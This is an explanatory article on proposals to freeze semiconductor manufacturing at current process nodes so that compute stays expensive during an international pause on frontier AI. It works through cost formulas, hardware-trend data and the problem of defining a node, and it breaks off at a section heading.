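# Freezing semiconductor manufacturing progress to hold the price of compute constant

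## What is a semiconductor freeze, and who has proposed one?

A semiconductor freeze is a proposed rule that would let factories go on making computer chips with today's manufacturing processes and would forbid any more advanced process. It would support something larger, a long international halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. Building such a system takes an enormous amount of computation, and governments can police a ban most easily while that computation costs so much that only a few large companies and states can buy it. But computing power has grown cheaper for as long as electronic computers have existed. If it goes on doing so, more people can afford a forbidden project in every year that the halt lasts. A freeze would try to hold the price of compute where it stands. (The price of compute here means the full cost of a unit of computation, including the chips, the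 energy and the data centre around them.)

No government has adopted such a rule, and hardly anyone has proposed it in exactly this form. The closest proposals would block faster computers of every kind, block only one class of chip, or end AI chip production altogether.

### Chips, fabs and FLOP

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors, the electronic switches that do the computing. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips other firms design. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, relies on a foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them.

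The semiconductor industry counts its progress in process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology with names such as "7 nm" or "2 nm". The number once described a length on the chip in nanometres but is now only a label. A new node generally fits more transistors into the same area, which is how the industry has kept up Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge. Most kinds of chip are still made on older, "mature" nodes.

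The fineness of a chip's pattern depends mainly on lithography, the printing of circuits on a wafer with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes EUV machines. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to AI development, gives the price of a lithography machine as $200 million in *Building the Pause Button*.

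An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Writers on the subject usually measure a cluster of these chips, whatever their make, in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100. They measure a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, in FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, from FLOPS, the number of operations per second, which measures how fast the hardware is. A slow cluster can still complete a very large run given enough uninterrupted time.

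A halt would try to control training, because training a model takes much more hardware than running it. Peter Barnett estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, and that a few can then run it.

### What the halt is for

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Its researchers think AI companies are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, before they build a superintelligence that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop further advances in AI, potentially for decades, while people keep using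 existing AI. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a record of solving their problems over several years and governments had strong controls on misuse. The MIRI researchers concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they want to be ready for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that much hardware (16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025) and partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

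Both of those reasons weaken as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computing speed halves every two and a half years, then after ten years the 16-chip cluster would cost about $31,000, the price of a car. The original $500,000 would buy 256 H100-equivalents, which could finish the forbidden run in about six weeks. Inspectors enforcing the same rule would have to look for far more potential offenders, with far less time to find each one.

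### The erosion argument

Matthew Barnett (a different person from Peter Barnett) put this problem in general form in 2023. Suppose, he argued, that an international ban on the technology made computer hardware 1,000% more expensive to produce, so that it cost eleven times as much as before. The price of computation has fallen by half roughly every two to three years since 1945. If that continued under the ban, the number of halvings *n* needed to cancel the increase would satisfy

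2^*n* = 11, which gives *n* = log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5.

After an elevenfold increase, hardware would return to its old price in seven years if prices halved every two years, and in a little over ten if they halved every three. In Barnett's example, 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, based on one estimate of the computation a human brain performs. That much computation cost on the order of $1 million in 2023. An elevenfold increase would raise the cost to $11 million, and it would fall back to $1 million some time in the early 2030s.

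Whatever the exact numbers, the time a ban lasts grows only with the logarithm of the price increase. A ban that raised prices a hundredfold, which is hard to imagine any government managing, would be offset after 6.6 halvings, or 13 to 20 years. To offset thirty years of halving every two and a half years, a ban would have to raise the price about 4,000 times. The case for a freeze is that a government that wants a halt to last for decades has to slow the halving itself, because making hardware expensive once is not enough.

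A halving time of two to three years still looks plausible for recent hardware, though the available figures don't firmly establish it. If, as Scher and colleagues' figures suggest, 16 H100s cost $500,000 in 2025 and deliver 10^24 FLOP in two years, the hardware for Barnett's human-level run cost about half a million dollars, down from his estimate of a million in 2023. That is one halving in two years, at the fast end of his range. This is only a weak check, because his figure was an order-of-magnitude estimate and the later one leaves out electricity and buildings. The later figure also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same run needs twice the hardware and there is no fall in cost. A rough halving time is enough for the argument, since even halving every four years would cancel an elevenfold increase in 14 years, well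 short of "decades".

Barnett was arguing against an indefinite pause. He thought that as training became cheap, only something close to a global police state could sustain a ban, and that better algorithms would also lower the cost. People who favour limits on hardware can accept nearly all of his premises, but they disagree with him about whether governments could stop the price of compute from falling.

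*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives a newer version of the erosion argument, based on the growing quantity of compute. It models a leading country that has paused and a follower six months behind, with each country's stock of compute doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years later it needs only 5.74 months, because it has much more hardware. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. The price of compute still cannot be the only concern, because if chips stopped improving but fabs kept running at full capacity, the stock of compute would continue to grow. The agreement would erode more slowly only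 to the extent that the stock grew more slowly.

### Four policies that are easy to confuse

Proposals to act on chip manufacturing differ in what they would stop, and a foundry such as TSMC would notice the differences at once.

Under a **node freeze**, TSMC could keep running its current processes, and even build ten more fabs for them, but it could not bring the next process into production. Under an **output cap**, it could move to the next process but could make only a fixed number of chips or wafers a year. Under a **tracking regime**, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fab to a data centre its owner has declared, and would monitor how the owner uses it there. This would not restrict the process or the number of chips made. **Dismantling** goes furthest, because governments would close the fabs that make advanced AI chips and collect the chips already sold.

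A node freeze is meant to control the price of compute. An output cap limits the quantity instead, and may well make chips more expensive by keeping them scarce. Tracking lets governments see who holds the hardware, which neither a freeze nor a cap does, but it gets more laborious as hardware becomes cheap and common. Governments could combine these measures, and some of the proposals do.

Rules also differ in whether they restrict a process or a type of chip. Fabs use some of the same processes for AI accelerators and smartphone chips. A ban on better accelerators would let TSMC develop its next node for smartphone chips, but a node freeze would not.

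### The proposals up to 2025

The computer scientist Berglas made one of the early proposals in a paper that dates from between 2009 and 2012, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). Berglas expected that as AI came close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step, and that nobody could prevent this by controlling knowledge. New chips, however, need large investments, many kinds of specialist and extremely precise machinery, so he proposed a moratorium on producing faster computers ("Just make it illegal to build the chips"). He cited the control of nuclear fuel as a precedent, because making an atomic bomb is fairly easy for someone who already has the plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to get. His proposal resembles a node freeze, but it limits the speed of the computer and does not mention the manufacturing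 process.

Berglas later gave up the idea. Sotala and Yampolskiy, whom Gwern also quotes, report from personal communication that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent human-level AI. They don't give his reasons, so it is hard to know how much weight his change of mind deserves.

Gwern's essay asks whether a powerful organisation, such as a united UN Security Council, could slow Moore's law if it wanted to. He does not propose a freeze, and he says the argument for wanting to slow Moore's law is "a case I cannot make nor will make here". He was interested in the question because he expected slower hardware to delay brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. He concluded that states could slow Moore's law because the chip industry was so concentrated. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the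 world's chip manufacturing, and the number making chips at the leading edge had fallen from twenty at the old 130 nm node to five at 22 and 20 nm.

Gwern also distinguished two ways of attacking Moore's law, which correspond to freezing and dismantling. A government could end the research, and prices would level off after manufacturers found some further savings in existing fabs. Or it could destroy the fabs, so that the research could not be put to use. He gave little evidence that prices would level off, and a node freeze depends on that claim. He also considered it a remote possibility that China would ever join such a plan, because its government's chief mandate is economic growth.

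*Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, narrows the target to SIMD chips, which apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. (The Overton window is the range of policies that the public will take seriously.) The post extends Berglas's nuclear comparison. Research took less than 10% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and most of the effort went into producing fissile material, an industry about as large as car manufacturing was at the time. Controls on proliferation therefore focus on the material and its supply chain. By this reasoning, a government that persuaded 99% of AI researchers to behave would still face a threat from the remaining 1%, whereas making a chip takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, whose assets the government can seize.

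The restriction to SIMD chips has a political purpose. Other industries would fight a halt to all chip making, but parallel processors have few uses besides AI, mainly video games and cryptocurrency mining. The post leaves out the manufacturing process. A company could obey a ban on faster parallel chips while moving everything else it makes to the next process node, and anyone who broke the ban could then use that node to make a much better accelerator.

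PauseAI comes closest to proposing a general freeze. In *Implementing a Pause internationally*, the group starts with export controls on AI chips and records of their sale. It notes that training a model like GPT-4 took about 25,000 Nvidia A100s at $10,000 each, a total of $250 million that few could afford. But a pause may have to last many years, and Moore's law will lower that cost, so PauseAI argues that regulation has to tighten over time. It concludes that "at some point, we should no longer allow hardware to become more capable." This is Matthew Barnett's erosion argument, used to support a limit. PauseAI doesn't specify a date, node or measure of capability, so its proposal is more a statement of direction than a policy.

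Others would stop production outright. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the same forum as the SIMD proposal, calls for a full halt to making and selling new AI accelerators for training clusters, enforced by export controls on EUV machines. It argues that fabs are much harder to hide than data centres, which it considers easy to hide. This is only partly right, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, though the search becomes quite difficult below 100. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the worry about other industries by suggesting that fabs could keep making phone chips after a shutdown, while monitors made sure that they produced nothing specialised for AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues,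 one of whom belongs to PauseAI, prefer rationing. They list production quotas among eleven mechanisms for a "pause button", along with chip registries and checks on buyers.

The MIRI draft of November 2025 contains parts of nearly all these policies. It is mainly a tracking regime, though readers can easily mistake it for a production ban. AI chip production continues, and inspectors track the chips and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, from fabrication to installation. Only a plant that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. The coalition's executive council may also set an output cap, a limit on how many AI chips the world makes in a year, so that no country can build up a large reserve and then leave the agreement. The commentary includes a ban on all new AI chips as the alternative if tracking chips and preventing smuggling turned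 out to be infeasible.

A different article, on research, comes closest to a node freeze. It restricts advances in the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research a country must monitor and which it must prohibit, so the strength of the freeze would depend on their decisions. Scher and colleagues justify these limits as an aid to verification, not as a way to control the price of compute. An efficient chip draws less power and makes a secret data centre easier to hide, and a new way of manufacturing chips could break up the concentrated industry that makes monitoring possible.

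The MIRI researchers also considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the means of making them, but rejected the idea. A country that wanted to break such an agreement might need a decade or more to build what it lacked, which would give others time to intervene. The researchers accept that advantage, but judged that it was not clearly worth losing all the useful work that AI chips do, provided that inspectors can keep track of the chips.

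### What 2026 added

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, considered the same trade-off in April 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. He called for governments to dismantle the compute supply chain systematically, buying out the companies and paying people to hand in chips. He argued that consumers would lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. He expected governments to watch their citizens more and more closely if dangerous AI gets steadily cheaper to build, and he saw removing the hardware as a way to avoid that mass surveillance. He did not say how much of TSMC, which also makes the chips for phones and laptops, would have to close.

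In August, Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, limited his proposal for chips to tracking them. He thinks governments will find it considerably easier to track new chips from a handful of fabs than to find the ones already sold, and he warns that once AI hardware has spread widely, this may be effectively irreversible. His plan would also restrict research on more capable AI and on ways of training it across scattered clusters.

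Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the United States Congress in September. Maura Barrett reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. These measures apply to AI systems and the companies that build them, not to chip manufacturing.

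The 2026 proposal that deals most directly with manufacturing is again Krueger's, and it is milder than his call in April. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a "hardwired pause" that he worked out with 26 researchers. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models, so a stolen or smuggled chip could not be used to build a more capable system. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Controlling 99.9% would still leave a thousand chips out of every million, and by the MIRI draft's arithmetic, a thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks.

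A hardwired pause also differs from a node freeze, because it changes what a chip can do and is compatible with any manufacturing process. Running an approved model could keep getting cheaper with each new node, while the hardware available for training shrank to whatever governments had failed to collect.

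## Why does computing power get cheaper, and how much of that comes from the factory?

A node freeze would hold back the fab. The price of compute depends on the fab, but also on what designers do with the transistors, on how hard the owner works the chip, and on everything else the owner has to buy. The cost of one FLOP is

*P* / (*R* × *u* × *L*) + *e* × *p* + *s*

where *P* is the price of the chip, *R* its peak speed in FLOP per second, *u* its utilisation (the share of that peak it achieves, averaged over its life) and *L* its lifetime in seconds. The energy used per FLOP is *e*, and *p* is the price of electricity. The last term, *s*, covers the servers, networking and building, spread over all the FLOP the chip ever performs.

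### What one training run costs

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and uses 700 watts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the chip's 2023 price at $30,000. If the chip lasts five years and achieves 40% of that speed, it performs 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in its lifetime. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, therefore takes the lifetime output of about 16 chips, which cost $476,000.

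Electricity adds much less. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server, the switches and the cooling bring the total power draw of a recent Nvidia system to about 2.44 times that of its chips. At that ratio, each H100 accounts for 1.7 kilowatts, so the run's 694,000 chip-hours use 1.19 million kilowatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, Epoch AI's average for American data centres, the electricity costs $99,000.

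The same sum for a chip on sale in 2026 needs a few more assumptions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's B300 at 1,100 watts and 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of accelerator Nvidia makes.) Speed usually halves when the numbers get twice as long, so the B300's 16-bit speed is about 2.25 × 10^15. Its price has to be worked out from that of its successor, Rubin. Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 for a Rubin chip, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports that this is 57% more than the previous chip, which makes a B300 about $35,000. A rack of 72 costs about $4 million,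 so the rest of the rack adds some 60% to the price of the chips, and the table uses the same percentage for the H100. The table's building costs are based on Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt of server power and the assumption that a building outlasts three generations of chips.

| Cost of 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic | H100 at 2023 price | B300 at 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $476,000 | $247,000 |
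| Servers and networking | $285,000 | $148,000 |
| Building | $79,000 | $55,000 |
| Electricity | $99,000 | $69,000 |
| Total | $939,000 | $519,000 |
| Share that is electricity | 11% | 13% |

The H100 total is close to the $1 million that Matthew Barnett gave for the same amount of computation in 2023. The electricity share is probably a little high, because the table leaves out interest and assumes the chips always draw full power. In Epoch AI's fuller model of a one-gigawatt data centre, electricity is about 7% of the annual cost. The B300 costs may be too low, since Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* reports that purchase orders from August 2026 put a rack closer to $5 million.

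By these figures, the run became 1.8 times cheaper in three years, or about 22% a year. That is considerably slower than the usual estimates of progress in AI hardware, mainly because the table keeps the arithmetic at 16 bits.

Rubin, which reached customers in the second half of 2026, performs 35 × 10^15 operations per second when training in 4-bit arithmetic, according to Hashrate Index. If a developer could do the entire run in 4-bit numbers, at the same 40% utilisation, it would use up $49,000 worth of a $7.8 million Rubin rack. On a B300 rack, the run would use up $63,000 worth in 4-bit, against $395,000 in 16-bit. Most of the saving therefore comes from using shorter numbers, and moving from B300 to Rubin cuts the 4-bit cost by about a fifth.

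### How fast the price has been falling

The most current series, from Epoch AI, divides the total computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, still gives that doubling time. The erosion argument assumes somewhat slower progress, with the price of compute halving every two to three years.

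Twelve quarters is a short record, though, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. The H100's price fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 in two years, so nearly all the improvement came from replacing it with newer designs.

The 49% figure also relies on a measure that slightly overstates the newest chips' performance. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the bits in each operation, which should cancel out any gain from shorter numbers. But the B300 runs 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so it still scores 56% higher in 4-bit. A developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers doesn't get that gain.

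Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar trend over a longer period. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, doubling about every two years. They could find no launch price for roughly a third of the chips, and Nvidia's big customers negotiate their own prices anyway. Still, two years looks like a fair central estimate of the doubling time.

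Energy efficiency has improved at almost the same rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026) repeats the 40% figure. Efficiency gains for computers in general have slowed. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, but only every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, according to figures cited by Burns in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (2024). Electricity is about a tenth of the total cost, so efficiency has little direct effect on the price. It matters more because it determines how many chips a given power supply can run.

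### Nvidia's own accounting

People who doubt that fabs matter much often cite Dally's breakdown of where the gains came from. In his 2023 talk, he compared Nvidia's K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He split this thousandfold gain into four factors, with the manufacturing process contributing a factor of only 2.5. He updated the breakdown to include Blackwell in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), and gave much the same figures in a *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) lecture posted in June 2026. The factors multiply, so the last column gives each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

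| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell | Share of the longer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Two dies in place of one | none | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

Shorter number formats save energy because multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy to about a quarter. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. Nvidia went from 32 bits in 2012 to 16, then 8, and now 4.

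The complex instructions run on matrix units that Nvidia calls tensor cores. A chip spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction, whatever the instruction does. An ordinary multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so in 2012 nearly all the energy went to this overhead. One tensor core instruction performs 128 operations on small matrices, which cuts the overhead to about a fifth of the total energy. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can do this when at least two of every four values in a matrix are zero, which doubles their theoretical speed.

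A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and lithography machines limit its size. For Blackwell, Nvidia joined two dies of the maximum size and sold them as one chip. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) treats such advanced packaging as a source of progress alongside smaller transistors, because it gives a chip more area than one die allows.

Dally's arithmetic is sound, but he measured performance per chip, and chips now cost more. Epoch AI calculates that, after inflation, a Blackwell GB300 (a B300 sold as part of a rack) costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost in 2016. A second die doubles the chip's speed but also the silicon in it, so it does little to make a FLOP cheaper. The chips also draw more power. In Dally's figures, performance rose 5,000-fold while performance per watt rose 1,250-fold.

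His 3× for the process also reflects a choice, because he counted only the improvement in performance per watt between the 28 nm and 4 nm nodes. Over roughly the same span, TSMC's transistor density rose more than eightfold, from 16.6 million to 138.2 million per square millimetre, according to figures in Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*. That increase matters to a designer who needs room for tensor cores.

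The 16× for number formats may also include some gains from smaller transistors. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the length of the numbers twice. An H100 runs only twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, and if each halving doubles the speed, the two together give 4×. Part of the remaining factor of 4 presumably came from fitting more arithmetic units onto the chip, which is much easier when the transistors are smaller.

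### Could designers have done it without new nodes?

Manufacturing progress may also account for the design gains, because tensor cores are made of transistors and only new nodes supply more of them. Nvidia has twice released successive generations on the same process, which is close to an experiment on this question.

Nvidia's Pascal, Volta and Turing chips, released between 2016 and 2018, all used a 16 nm process. In Dally's chart, their performance rises from 21 to 261 trillion operations per second, a twelvefold gain in about two years without a new node. Volta introduced the first tensor cores, and Turing extended them to 8-bit numbers. On this evidence, the objection fails, at least for the past. Designers had a lot of room to improve performance because Nvidia had built its earlier chips for graphics and scientific computing.

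The move from the H100 to Blackwell suggests the opposite. Dally labels the two processes 5 nm and 4 nm, but Stratechery explains that TSMC's "4 nm" is a third-generation 5 nm process, so this was hardly a new node either. Peak speed rose fivefold, but a factor of two came from the second die and another factor of two from going from 8 bits to 4, which leaves a factor of 1.25. In 16-bit arithmetic, each die of a B300 is only about an eighth faster than an H100.

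If governments had frozen manufacturing at 5 nm in 2022 but allowed refinements of that process, Nvidia could still have built Blackwell, and most of the rise in Epoch AI's series since 2023 would still have happened. But the gain came largely from changes that designers can make only once or twice. There isn't much room to shorten numbers below 4 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the shortening can continue. For the same reason, they reject "Huang's law", Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years, which compares the 16-bit speed of a 2016 chip with the 4-bit speed of a 2024 one. Instruction overhead is down to about 11%, so removing it entirely would add little. Nvidia has already removed most of the 64-bit units that scientists use from the B300, which left more space for tensor cores.

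Dally is more optimistic. He expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve efficiency another tenfold, though he set no date. If that took ten years, efficiency would improve by about 26% a year, which is slower than in the past but would still halve the cost of computation every three years. He is predicting the success of his own research department, but he has a good record with such predictions.

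Memory and networking enter the formula mainly through utilisation, because a processor performs no FLOP while it waits for data. If utilisation drops from 40% to 20%, the hardware cost of a run doubles. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic, even though HBM more than doubled the bandwidth of Nvidia's best data-centre chips when it arrived in 2016. Memory has also become expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that memory and storage together now make up about a quarter of the cost of a Rubin rack.

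Networking has made training runs larger more than it has made them cheaper. According to Dally, the computation used to train a leading model grew ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024, with a factor of 5,000 coming from improvements in single chips and a factor of 2,000 from running thousands of chips together. Good switches keep those chips from waiting on one another. For example, Nvidia's switches can add up results as they pass through the network, which halves the traffic for that step.

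### Is a transistor still getting cheaper?

For decades, each new node made transistors cheaper. This was the most direct way fabs lowered the price of compute. Stratechery calculates the price per transistor by dividing TSMC's introductory price for a wafer by the number of transistors that fit on it. The figures for older nodes are approximate.

| TSMC node | Year | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
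|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $1,650 | $6.87 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (improved version) | 2023 | $20,000 | $1.31 |

The price of a transistor fell by about 14% a year up to 2011 and by about 5% a year from then until 2023. It rose at 5 nm, the first node that required expensive EUV machines. Even the 5% figure may be too high. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that the cost of a transistor has stayed flat from one generation to the next since 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

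Newer prices seem to support Shah, though the matter isn't settled. TechNode (2025) reports that a 3 nm wafer costs $25,000 to $27,000, compared with $20,000 in the table. At that price a billion transistors cost about $1.70, the same as at 5 nm. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives a lower range for 3 nm, $18,000 to $20,000. Both sources put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. To keep the price per transistor level, TSMC would have to fit 11% to 67% more transistors onto a 2 nm wafer than onto a 3 nm one, depending on which 3 nm price is right. HWCooling reports a possible price of $45,000 for the node after that, which would require another 50% more transistors per wafer, but each new process adds less density than the one before.

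This matters less for AI than one might expect, because wafers are a small part of what a data centre costs. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an analyst estimates that the foundry gets only 2.5% to 3% of the capital cost of a data centre full of Blackwell chips. A new node lowers the price of compute mainly by providing more FLOP for the same spending on packaging, racks, buildings, power supply and Nvidia's profit.

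### How much a freeze could stop

Taking Dally's figure at face value gives a lower limit on the effect. A factor of three in 12 years is 9.6% a year, which is about a quarter of the 41% yearly growth in performance per dollar, again on a logarithmic scale. A freeze that removed this gain would leave growth of about 28% a year, and the price of compute would halve every 2.8 years instead of every two.

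For the high estimate, suppose that every increase in transistor density produced extra FLOP at no extra cost. TSMC's density grew by about 24% a year between its 28 nm process of 2011 and its improved 3 nm process of 2023. Without that growth, FLOP per dollar would grow by about 14% a year, and the price of compute would halve every 5.4 years. This overstates the effect of a freeze, because wafers became more expensive and density has recently grown more slowly, by about 16% a year between 5 nm and 3 nm.

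Judging by past trends, a node freeze could stop at most about three-fifths of the yearly fall in the price of compute, and perhaps only a quarter. Over ten years, the price would still fall by a factor of between 4 and 12, instead of 31. The effect would also be delayed. Nvidia built Blackwell on the 5 nm family when TSMC was already selling 3 nm chips, so a freeze at the leading edge would leave accelerator designers at least one denser process to move to before it held them back.

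The fab's share of future progress may differ from its past share. If designers are running out of bits to remove, the price of compute will fall more slowly and more of the decline will have to come from new nodes, so a freeze would stop a larger share of it. But if Dally gets his further tenfold gain within ten years, the price will keep halving every three years on existing processes.

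## What exactly would the rule forbid?

"No better than today's node" would be an unclear limit because chipmakers don't all follow the same sequence of processes. TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which make the most advanced logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store data), each have their own processes, their own names for them, and several more in development.

| Company | In production in late 2026 | Due in 2027 | Due in 2028 | Due in 2029 or later |
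|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2, with N2P due by the end of the year | A16, N2X | A14, N2U | A13, A12 |
| Samsung | SF2 | SF2P+ (2027 or 2028) | | SF1.4 (2029), SF1.4+ (2030) |
| Intel | 18A | | 14A | |

*Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (Silicon Semiconductor) and *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) give TSMC's dates. *Ecco i chip del futuro* (TuttoAndroid, 2026) describes six versions of Samsung's 2 nm process, and *三星晶圆代工计划2030年推出第二代1.4nm工艺制程SF1.4+* (IT之家, 2026) gives Samsung's plans up to 2030. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports Intel's next step. Intel also began trial production of an improved 18A in June, which runs 9% faster on the same power according to *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production* (Roach, 2026).

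### Where does today's node end?

The A in the newer names stands for ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14, 14A and SF1.4 all carry the same number, but they are different processes. Even within the 2 nm generation now in production, density varies considerably. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, estimated in 2025 that TSMC's N2 fits 313 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. If governments capped density at TSMC's level, Intel and Samsung could still increase theirs by about a third, which is more than TSMC expects to gain by moving from N2 to A14.

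On a "2 nm" chip, the transistor gates (the parts that switch the current) repeat about every 50 nm, yet American law sometimes treats such labels as actual lengths. In the rules for companies that take US chip subsidies, eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* defines the "28-nanometer generation" as having a gate at least 28 nm long, a test that works only for older, flat transistors.

The rule would also have to define how much a company may refine a process it already has. TSMC's A13 is A14 printed about 3% smaller in each direction, which saves 6% of the area. TSMC (2026) says that customers' designs carry over without changes to the design rules, so freezing those rules would not prevent the shrink. Few people would call A13 a new generation, but a fab that increased its density by 6% every year would fit 1.8 times as many transistors into the same area after ten years. A rule against any change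 would be too strict, since engineers could not fix defects or replace a chemical that a supplier had stopped making.

The choice of date also matters. TSMC told Tom's Hardware that its A16 process would be ready for production in 2026 but that volume production would begin in 2027, when customers want it. A freeze dated December 2026 might therefore allow or forbid A16, depending on whether "existing" means developed or in use.

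US export controls offer one way to avoid the labels. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the controls, restricts equipment and other exports that would help China make "advanced-node" chips. According to Holland & Knight (2024), a logic chip is advanced-node if its process is called 16/14 nm or less, or if its transistors are non-planar. A planar transistor lies flat in the silicon. In later designs, the channel that carries the current stands up as a fin or consists of thin sheets with the gate wrapped around them. An inspector with an electron microscope can see the difference, whatever the manufacturer calls the process.

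No equally convenient line exists for 2026. N2, SF2 and 18A all use wrapped sheets already. The next structural change is to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which Intel does in 18A and TSMC will first do in A16. A ban on back-side wiring would outlaw 18A, which Intel already runs. Without that ban, TSMC could introduce A16, which uses 15% to 20% less power than N2P at the same speed and fits 7% to 10% more transistors in the same area. The change after that is to stack one transistor on top of another, which has worked in test circuits, according to Silicon Semiconductor. All three companies could comply with a ban on stacking today, but it would still let TSMC introduce A14, A13 and A12.

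### Pitch, density and light

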